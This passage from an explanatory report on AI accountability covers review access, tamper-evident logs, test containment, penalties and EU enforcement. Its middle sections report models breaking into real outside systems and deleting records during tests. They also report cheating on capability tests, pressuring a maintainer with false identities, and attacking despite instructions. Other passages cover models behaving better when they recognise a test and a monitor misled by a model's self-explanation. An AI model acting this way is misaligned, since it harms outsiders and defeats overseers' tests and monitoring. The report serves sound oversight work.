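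Secure access also leaves the public dependent on the reviewer. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". When METR published its assessment the following month, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing but cannot check METR's reasoning, though a second reviewer with the same access could.

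### Whether the evidence is sound

A reviewer can trust a log only as much as they trust the people who can edit it. If managers at the benefits office can edit the decision log, the reviewer has only the managers' account of what happened.

A *tamper-evident log* reduces this problem. The software gives each entry a *hash*, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone later alters entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A manager who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the software should send the latest hash to the auditor every day. The recalculated hashes would then not match the auditor's copies. This method can reveal changes to existing entries, but it can't reveal that an entry was false when it was first recorded.

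A log may also be genuine but incomplete. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought the model might have reached the internet. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The fourth incident might have gone unnoticed if nobody outside the company had asked for the records.

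The simplest check on coverage is to compare the log with a count from another source. Suppose the payment system shows that the benefits office decided 10,000 cases in a month, but the log contains only 9,850. The auditor redoes the decisions in a random sample of 250 logged cases and finds no errors. By the earlier rule for clean samples, the log probably contains fewer than 118 errors (1.2%). But all 150 missing cases could be wrong, so the total could be as high as 268, or 2.7% of all cases.

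The reviewer must also confirm that the reviewed version is the one in use. If the provider supplies the files, the reviewer can compare their hashes. The settings must match too, since a changed instruction or filter can alter a system's behaviour even if the model is unchanged. If the system runs on the provider's own computers, the reviewer can run 200 recent cases through the reviewed version. If every recommendation matches, the two versions probably differ in fewer than 1.5% of cases. Advanced models may answer the same question differently each time, so the reviewer has to compare overall patterns in their answers.

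A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. In July, Anthropic said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed, as it had repeatedly written, that they were part of a simulation. After a closer analysis, the company concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that view despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. One of the company's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the same explanation.

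AISI has found that models cheat on capability tests in many ways, such as searching the internet for the solution. A reviewer therefore has to check how a model got its score before relying on that score.

### Tests that reached real people

A review can do harm if the test environment isn't closed. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one case, 15 outside systems installed malicious software that the model had published. In another, a model deleted a real company's records.

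AISI deliberately gave the models internet access to measure what they could do under realistic conditions. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise in July 2026. In ten of them, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

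According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI noticed the incident through its general security monitoring, because it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. Once alerted, staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It no longer allows open access as standard practice.

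AISI now wants staff to justify internet access each time, monitor tests live and check that the task can be solved in the intended way. In its October summary, AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A closed environment is less realistic and may hide what a model would do outside it. Preventing harm is still the right priority, because people outside the test never agreed to take part.

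A review contract should therefore name the person who confirms before the first run that the environment is closed, the person who watches the test and can stop it, and the person who warns outsiders if something escapes. The benefits office needs such precautions too, so its auditor should run invented claims on a copy of the system that isn't connected to payments or outgoing letters.

### Systems that recognise a test

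A system may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars had ordinary software that reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test. Measurements on the road showed that the cars emitted more in normal driving.

AISI faced a harder version of the problem when it investigated its incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Three newer Anthropic models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, each did so in 1% of runs or fewer.

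Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the newer models' lower attack rates to better *alignment* (how reliably a model acts as intended), because these models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs.

A simple formula shows how much recognition could hide. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, then

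*observed rate of bad behaviour = (1 − r) × b*

where *r* is the share of tests that the model recognises and *b* is the rate of bad behaviour in the others. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests. If it never recognises a test, its rate in real use may also be about 1%. If it recognises 90% of them, the rate when it suspects nothing is 10%. (These figures are invented.)

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more readily than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, partly because some models say they are in a simulation even during real use.

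Asking the model what it would do doesn't solve the problem. Mythos 5 often continued attacks that it said, when asked separately, would harm real people. Five other models frequently did the same. In 3 of 25 runs, Mythos 5 attacked even though its notes from earlier work contained an explicit instruction not to.

The findings come only from security exercises, and they rely heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasoning. AISI was also investigating its own incident, in close contact with the company that built the model. AISI has agreed to share the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which should help.

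Until better methods exist, a reviewer should report alongside the test results how often the system appeared to recognise that it was being tested, and compare its behaviour in tests with records of real use. For the benefits system, copies of real closed files make better test cases than invented claimants, whose paperwork may be tidy enough to reveal the test.

### From the draft to the expiry date

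Before publication, the organisation should have a chance to correct factual errors, since a reviewer may have misread a log or missed a document. But an organisation that is allowed to comment on everything can end up rewriting the conclusion, as officials did with the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt. Brundage and colleagues would let companies respond at set points, including to preliminary conclusions. The responses would be documented and, where appropriate, included in the final record. The reviewer should also publish a list of the changes made at the company's request.

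Jurkovic and colleagues came close to this. They disclosed that Anthropic could veto or redact their review, that it redacted nothing, and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto right is still a bad term to accept, because readers never hear about a review that a company has blocked.

The reviewer's conclusion has to distinguish "we found no evidence of danger" from "we found evidence of safety". Three weeks of black-box tests can justify only the first. A reviewer can also find a claim unsupported without finding it false. In May 2026, METR (2026) decided that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, because the staff survey behind it had problems such as a small sample. METR could say this without claiming that the risk was high.

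The published version should state the scope, the assurance level, the reasoning, and anything the reviewer asked for and did not get. Secrets can stay in a full version for directors and regulators. In one of its reviews, METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions drew on evidence the public could not see, which is a practice worth copying.

Every conclusion also needs an expiry date, because the system and its users keep changing. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-moving areas such as management once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents when they happen, and monitoring the system's behaviour continuously. A conclusion should lapse automatically after a material change. Nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material, so the reviewer should name in advance the events that would make the conclusion lapse.

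### A short review of the benefits office

Suppose a public auditor spends three months checking whether the benefits office complied with the rewritten oversight rule between January and June. The audit covers every recommendation to refuse, cut or end a benefit, including the overseers' work on it. Its criteria come from the rule, which requires overseers to correct at least 152 of 200 planted errors and wrongly reject no more than 4 of 200 correct cases.

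The auditor gets the claimants' documents, the decision log, the system's intermediate results and interviews with all six overseers. The software company refuses to show its training data. The payment system records 12,000 relevant decisions, but the log contains only 11,880. All 120 missing entries are from one week in March. The auditor runs 200 recent cases through the reviewed version, and every recommendation matches.

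The overseers correct 158 planted errors and wrongly reject 3 correct cases. The auditor's caseworkers also reassess 250 approved refusals and cuts without seeing the recommendations, and at first judge three to be wrong. The auditor sends the office the facts of each case, and the office produces a payslip showing that one refusal was right. In the other two, both the system and the overseer had counted a one-off bonus as regular pay, a kind of mistake that the planted errors did not include.

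The auditor then publishes this opinion:

> The office met the legal minimum for oversight of refusals and cuts from January to June. Overseers corrected 158 of 200 planted errors and wrongly rejected 3 of 200 correct cases. Of 250 approved decisions, 2 were wrong, so the true share of wrong decisions is probably below 3%. Both errors involved one-off bonuses, and other claimants may have suffered the same error. The assurance level is moderate. The auditor relied mainly on documents and tests, but would probably not have detected deliberate deception. This opinion does not cover awards, the 120 decisions missing from the log, or the training of the model, because the software company withheld the data. It expires on 30 June next year, or earlier if the software company changes the model or its settings, if the number of cases per overseer rises by more than 10%, if the rules on entitlement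 change, or if the log no longer matches the auditor's copies of its hashes.

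## Acting on findings: deadlines, penalties and the power to stop a system

The public auditor's opinion on the benefits office reports two wrong refusals and a gap in the log, but issuing it does not repay the claimants or restore the log. The office could file the opinion and continue as before, as Human Services did when tribunal members cancelled Robodebt debts one at a time.

### From a finding to a fix

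An organisation will struggle to ignore a finding if a named person must respond by a deadline, the reviewer tests the fix, missed deadlines go to someone more senior, and somebody can suspend the system. The auditor could attach this plan to its two findings:

| | One-off bonuses counted as regular pay | 120 decisions missing from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Who must respond | Head of claims | Head of IT |
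| First step | Within two working days, overseers start calculating income by hand in every case with a one-off payment | On the same day, IT staff secure all backups |
| Deadline | 30 days to correct the system | Ten working days to restore the entries or decide the cases again |
| New test | 60 cases with bonuses, no errors allowed | The log matches the payment system's count for a full month |
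| If the deadline passes | The system stops handling cases with one-off payments | The system stops recommending refusals and cuts |

Correcting the software does not help people the office has already harmed, so the office must also look for them. Two errors in 250 approved decisions is a rate of 0.8%. At that rate, nearly 100 of the 12,000 from those six months would be wrong, and the true number could be above 300. The office should search all 12,000 files for one-off payments, decide those cases again and pay what it owes without waiting for appeals.

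The new test should use cases the software company has not seen, or the company could correct only the cases it had already seen. If the system handles all 60 correctly, its error rate on such cases is probably below 5%, by the rule of three. Only the auditor should be able to close the finding, because a manager might call it resolved after sending staff a reminder.

The auditor must also be able to write directly to the ministry, and to the legislature if the ministry does nothing. In Robodebt, one manager's decision kept the brief on the pilot from the head of the department.

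### Stopping by default, or continuing by default

After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the US aviation regulator ordered airlines to update the pilots' manual, and the planes kept flying. After the second, in March 2019, it grounded the aircraft for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software. The grounding meant that Boeing had to show the plane was safe, instead of someone else having to show it was too dangerous to fly.

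A simple comparison can guide the choice between the two defaults. Suspend the system if

*chance that the finding is right × daily harm if it is right > daily cost of stopping*

Suppose the bonus error, if real, costs claimants $5,000 a day, and stopping the system costs the office $1,000 a day in extra work. The office should then stop the system as soon as it is more than 20% sure the error is real, rather than wait for proof.

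The default also determines whether a system's owner gains from delay. The owner benefits from every further meeting and request for clarification if the system keeps running until someone intervenes, but has a strong reason to fix the fault quickly if the system must stay off until then.

Stopping a faulty system by default works badly when the system prevents more harm than it causes. A hospital that switched off its stroke detector over a minor fault might miss more strokes, so it would do better to keep the detector running and have a second doctor read every scan. Reviewers may also hesitate to report a fault if they know the report will shut down a whole service.

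A narrow suspension reduces both problems. If deciding a claim without the system takes 25 minutes, deciding all 2,000 monthly refusals and cuts by hand would take 833 hours, almost all the time the six overseers have. If 5% of those cases involve a one-off payment, deciding only these by hand would take about 42 hours.

The plan must also say what happens to people while the system is off. The office could keep paying anyone whose benefit the system has marked for a cut, and have staff decide new claims first. The manager who promised the savings should not be able to switch the system back on.

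The EU's AI Act sets different defaults for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Under Article 26, deployers who have reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, stay in use unless the European Commission steps in.

### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if breaking it pays. A penalty deters such a company only if

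*chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach*

If a breach is worth $5 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must exceed $50 million to deter it. The table compares that figure with the maximum penalties for developers of advanced models.

| Law | Maximum penalty | When it would exceed $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | If turnover is above about $1.7 billion |
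| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | With more than 50 violations |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | With at least 18 violations |

SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation would not deter a breach worth $5 million to the developer, even if detection were certain. New York's RAISE Act is only slightly stronger, because the legislature cut the penalties to a tenth of those in the original bill. Both laws depend on the state's attorney general to bring a case.

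The EU's maximum fine looks much larger, but bigger companies can also gain more from a breach. If a breach has a 10% chance of being detected, a fine of 3% of annual turnover deters only breaches worth less than 0.3% of turnover, or about one day's revenue. A developer that skipped a safety test to release a model a month early might easily gain more than that. The Commission can also take a model off the market, which could cost such a developer far more than the fine.

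Legislators can also set daily penalties. Two US senators introduced a bill in September 2026 with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At the maximum rate, the penalty for a single violation would reach $5 million after 20 days and $50 million after 200, so a company would save money by fixing the fault quickly.

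Raising the chance of detection is often better than raising the penalty. If the chance doubles from 10% to 20%, the necessary penalty falls from $50 million to $25 million. New York City's department found one problem in companies where the State Comptroller found at least 17, so better inspections could have made detection many times more likely without changing the fines.

Regulators need legal powers to act on findings. NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, quotes the researcher Alex Engler's view that many federal agencies lacked the power to make companies keep their data, code and models or to demand to see them. An agency without these powers may find nothing left to inspect by the time it suspects a breach.

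### What the EU can enforce today

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Act's main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What applies | Maximum fine (the higher figure, for large companies) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
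| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models; duties to tell people about chatbots and deepfakes | €15 million or 3% |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | €35 million or 7% |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the Act's list, including hiring and public benefits | €15 million or 3% |
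| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | €15 million or 3% |

The date of the new bans comes from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Generative systems already on the market in August 2026 also had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output.

The human oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 are therefore not yet enforceable. If the benefits office were in the EU, nobody could fine it or its supplier under those articles before December 2027. Even then, a system whose design was already on the market can remain exempt from the new duties until its provider changes the design significantly. The original Act gave such systems in public authorities until August 2030 to comply. An office that wanted to avoid the rules would have a reason to buy early and refuse significant design changes.

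The Commission's AI Office can already demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to a model for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. A provider that refuses information or access can be fined for the refusal alone. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

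So far the AI Office has mainly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra ones for the providers of models that could cause large-scale harm, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents such providers.

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests in the summer. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models entered outside systems during security exercises. The AI Office considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked both for more information, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

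Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the companies might still have failed to assess risks properly during internal research. If that argument fails, the EU's strongest powers would not apply to some of the most dangerous incidents so far.

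Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

National authorities, which will handle most high-risk systems, are further behind. Only eight member states had told the Commission about their central contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. By the deterrence formula, a shortage of inspectors makes every fine in the table a weaker deterrent.

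### Whether federal law has displaced state law

US federal action has not overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

A bipartisan House draft bill from June 2026 would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

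*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws but would give the federal government the power to block unsafe models. This trade could strengthen enforcement, since neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act creates a regulator that approves models before release. A law that replaced the state penalties with disclosure requirements alone would weaken enforcement.

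### Why bigger penalties can fail

Large fines tend to lead to long legal battles. In 2009 the European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its market position, and an EU court annulled the fine almost thirteen years later. Large fines can also start political fights. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, President Trump threatened to respond with tariffs. A smaller fine that a company pays within a year may deter more than a huge one it expects to escape.

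Heavy penalties also give companies a reason to hide faults. A company that cares only about money will report a fault voluntarily only if

*fine after reporting < chance of detection × fine after hiding it*

If a company faces a $50 million fine and a 10% chance of detection, hiding a fault costs it $5 million on average. If it would pay the full fine after reporting the fault, it saves an average of $45 million by keeping quiet. Doubling the fine doubles that saving to $90 million. A regulator that wants companies to report faults must therefore cut the fine by more than 90% for companies that report, or detect more hidden faults. The reduction should not cover deliberate breaches, or companies could plan to break the rule and then report themselves.

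Penalties can also make overseers defensive. Suppose the benefits office punished each overseer for missed errors, and the false alarm rate rose from 2% to 10%. Overseers would reject 194 of the 1,940 correct refusals and cuts each month, more than three times the 60 incorrect decisions they are supposed to find. The penalty should fall on the organisation that sets the workload and buys the system.

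Fining a public body is a problem because the money comes from the same public budget that pays claimants. The AI Act lets each member state decide how far to fine public authorities. For the benefits office, automatically suspending the system would probably work better, since it would remove the savings that tempted managers to cut corners.

### A model of how large a contractual penalty can be

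Until the high-risk rules apply, a customer who wants reliable human oversight mostly has to secure it by contract. The customer cannot see whether a supplier's staff could catch the AI's mistakes, but a supplier with capable staff could show its confidence by promising to pay a large sum if an error gets through. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) modelled how large a promised payment courts would enforce. The model covers contractual penalties, not regulators' fines.

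Customers can't always prove that an error occurred, so the promised sum has to exceed the loss:

*necessary multiple of the loss = 1 ÷ chance of proving the failure*

If the customer can prove 68% of failures, the supplier must promise to pay about 1.47 times the loss for each proven failure for the customer to break even on average. Proof is less likely if the customer checks the work with an AI system built on the same model.

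American courts generally refuse to enforce a clause that goes far beyond a reasonable estimate of the loss. Since a 2015 ruling by the UK Supreme Court, English courts can enforce a larger sum if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer asks what would happen if courts counted the preservation of human oversight as such an interest. The model has a circular structure:

*next expected multiple = 1 + λ × F(m)*

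Here *m* is the multiple of the loss that businesses currently expect courts to enforce. *F(m)* is the share of cases in which a promise of that size would be enough to identify a capable supplier, and *λ* is the most that courts would add on top of the loss. Bauer sets *λ* at 3 for England.

The multiple that businesses expect at first determines where it settles, and the dividing line is 1.77. If they expect 2, enough promises work to raise the next expected multiple to 2.38, and it keeps rising until it reaches 4. If they expect 1.5, hardly any promises work, courts see almost no oversight to protect, and the multiple falls to 1, which is plain compensation.

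A loss of insurance can push the market past that threshold. Some insurers began excluding generative AI from their cover in January 2026. In the model, if suppliers can for three periods afford to pay only 1.5 times the loss, the expected multiple falls to 1 and stays there after insurance returns. If the exclusion lasts only one period, the market recovers.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that courts enforce the largest permitted sum whenever they recognise the interest, and otherwise enforce only the loss. The second is that they recognise the interest only if such promises would identify capable suppliers at the multiple businesses expect. Bauer shows that the dividing line would disappear if courts instead enforced a recognised clause only at that expected multiple. The shape of the curve depends on a third assumption, that cases differ and none is perfectly provable.

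A computer has checked the proof of the model's core, including the lasting collapse, but that check doesn't cover how judges behave. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised this interest. The figures are calibrated to legal sources and an earlier paper, not measured from contracts. Bauer also runs a compliance firm. The model is therefore useful as a warning that legal uncertainty could make oversight promises worthless, but unreliable for predicting when that would happen.

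Customers can also avoid much of the problem by replacing the penalty with a bonus. The benefits office could agree to pay its supplier $80,000 a quarter, plus $20,000 if the system passes the auditor's test. English courts apply the rule against penalties only to sums due after a breach, so a genuine bonus would normally fall outside it.

### Other ways to force a change

Whistleblowers can reveal problems that no outside test would find, but they need protection from retaliation and someone with the power to investigate. In 2015 Erika Cheung, a former laboratory worker at the blood-testing company Theranos, wrote to the US regulator of medical laboratories. The regulator's inspectors found serious faults, and the regulator revoked the laboratory's certificate the next year. Robodebt's compliance officers had no comparable body to turn to. The AI Office now has a secure channel for people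 who work with AI providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks.

*Incident reports* need a clear definition of an incident, a short deadline and a recipient who acts on them. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. People also need to feel safe reporting their own mistakes. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system at NASA. Incident reporting in AI is less developed. OpenAI and Anthropic informed EU officials about their models' hacking, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026), but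 a leading member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post.

A large customer can sometimes get a product changed faster than a regulator can. To do this, the customer needs a contract that lets it withhold payment or leave, and another way to do the work. In February 2022, after public criticism, the US tax agency said it would stop requiring taxpayers to verify their identity with face recognition from the company ID.me. ID.me then offered all its government customers an option without face recognition. The benefits office would have little power to force a change like this if it had lost the staff who could decide claims by hand.

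Insurers could charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them, but to do so they need data on how often AI systems fail and access to check clients' safeguards. An insurer that charges every company the same price gives them no reason to improve. The exclusions of January 2026 show the opposite danger. An insurer that withdraws from the market loses its influence over former clients' safeguards, and those clients may become unable to pay the people they harm.

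To sue over an AI system, the people it affects need evidence that the company usually holds, and a way to combine claims too small to bring alone. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday after employers using its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge let him pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. That decision made the case large enough to matter to Workday, though it did not establish that the tools discriminate.

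The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive in 2025. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules, which can require companies to disclose evidence and let courts presume a defect when proving one is excessively difficult. These rules cover harm such as injury and property damage, so a claimant who lost only benefits would need another legal route.

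Publishing test results works when the figures identify the company, allow comparison and reach people whose opinion the company cares about. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' software for identifying a person's gender from a photograph, which were highest for darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the next year, all three companies had cut their error rates for that group by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women.
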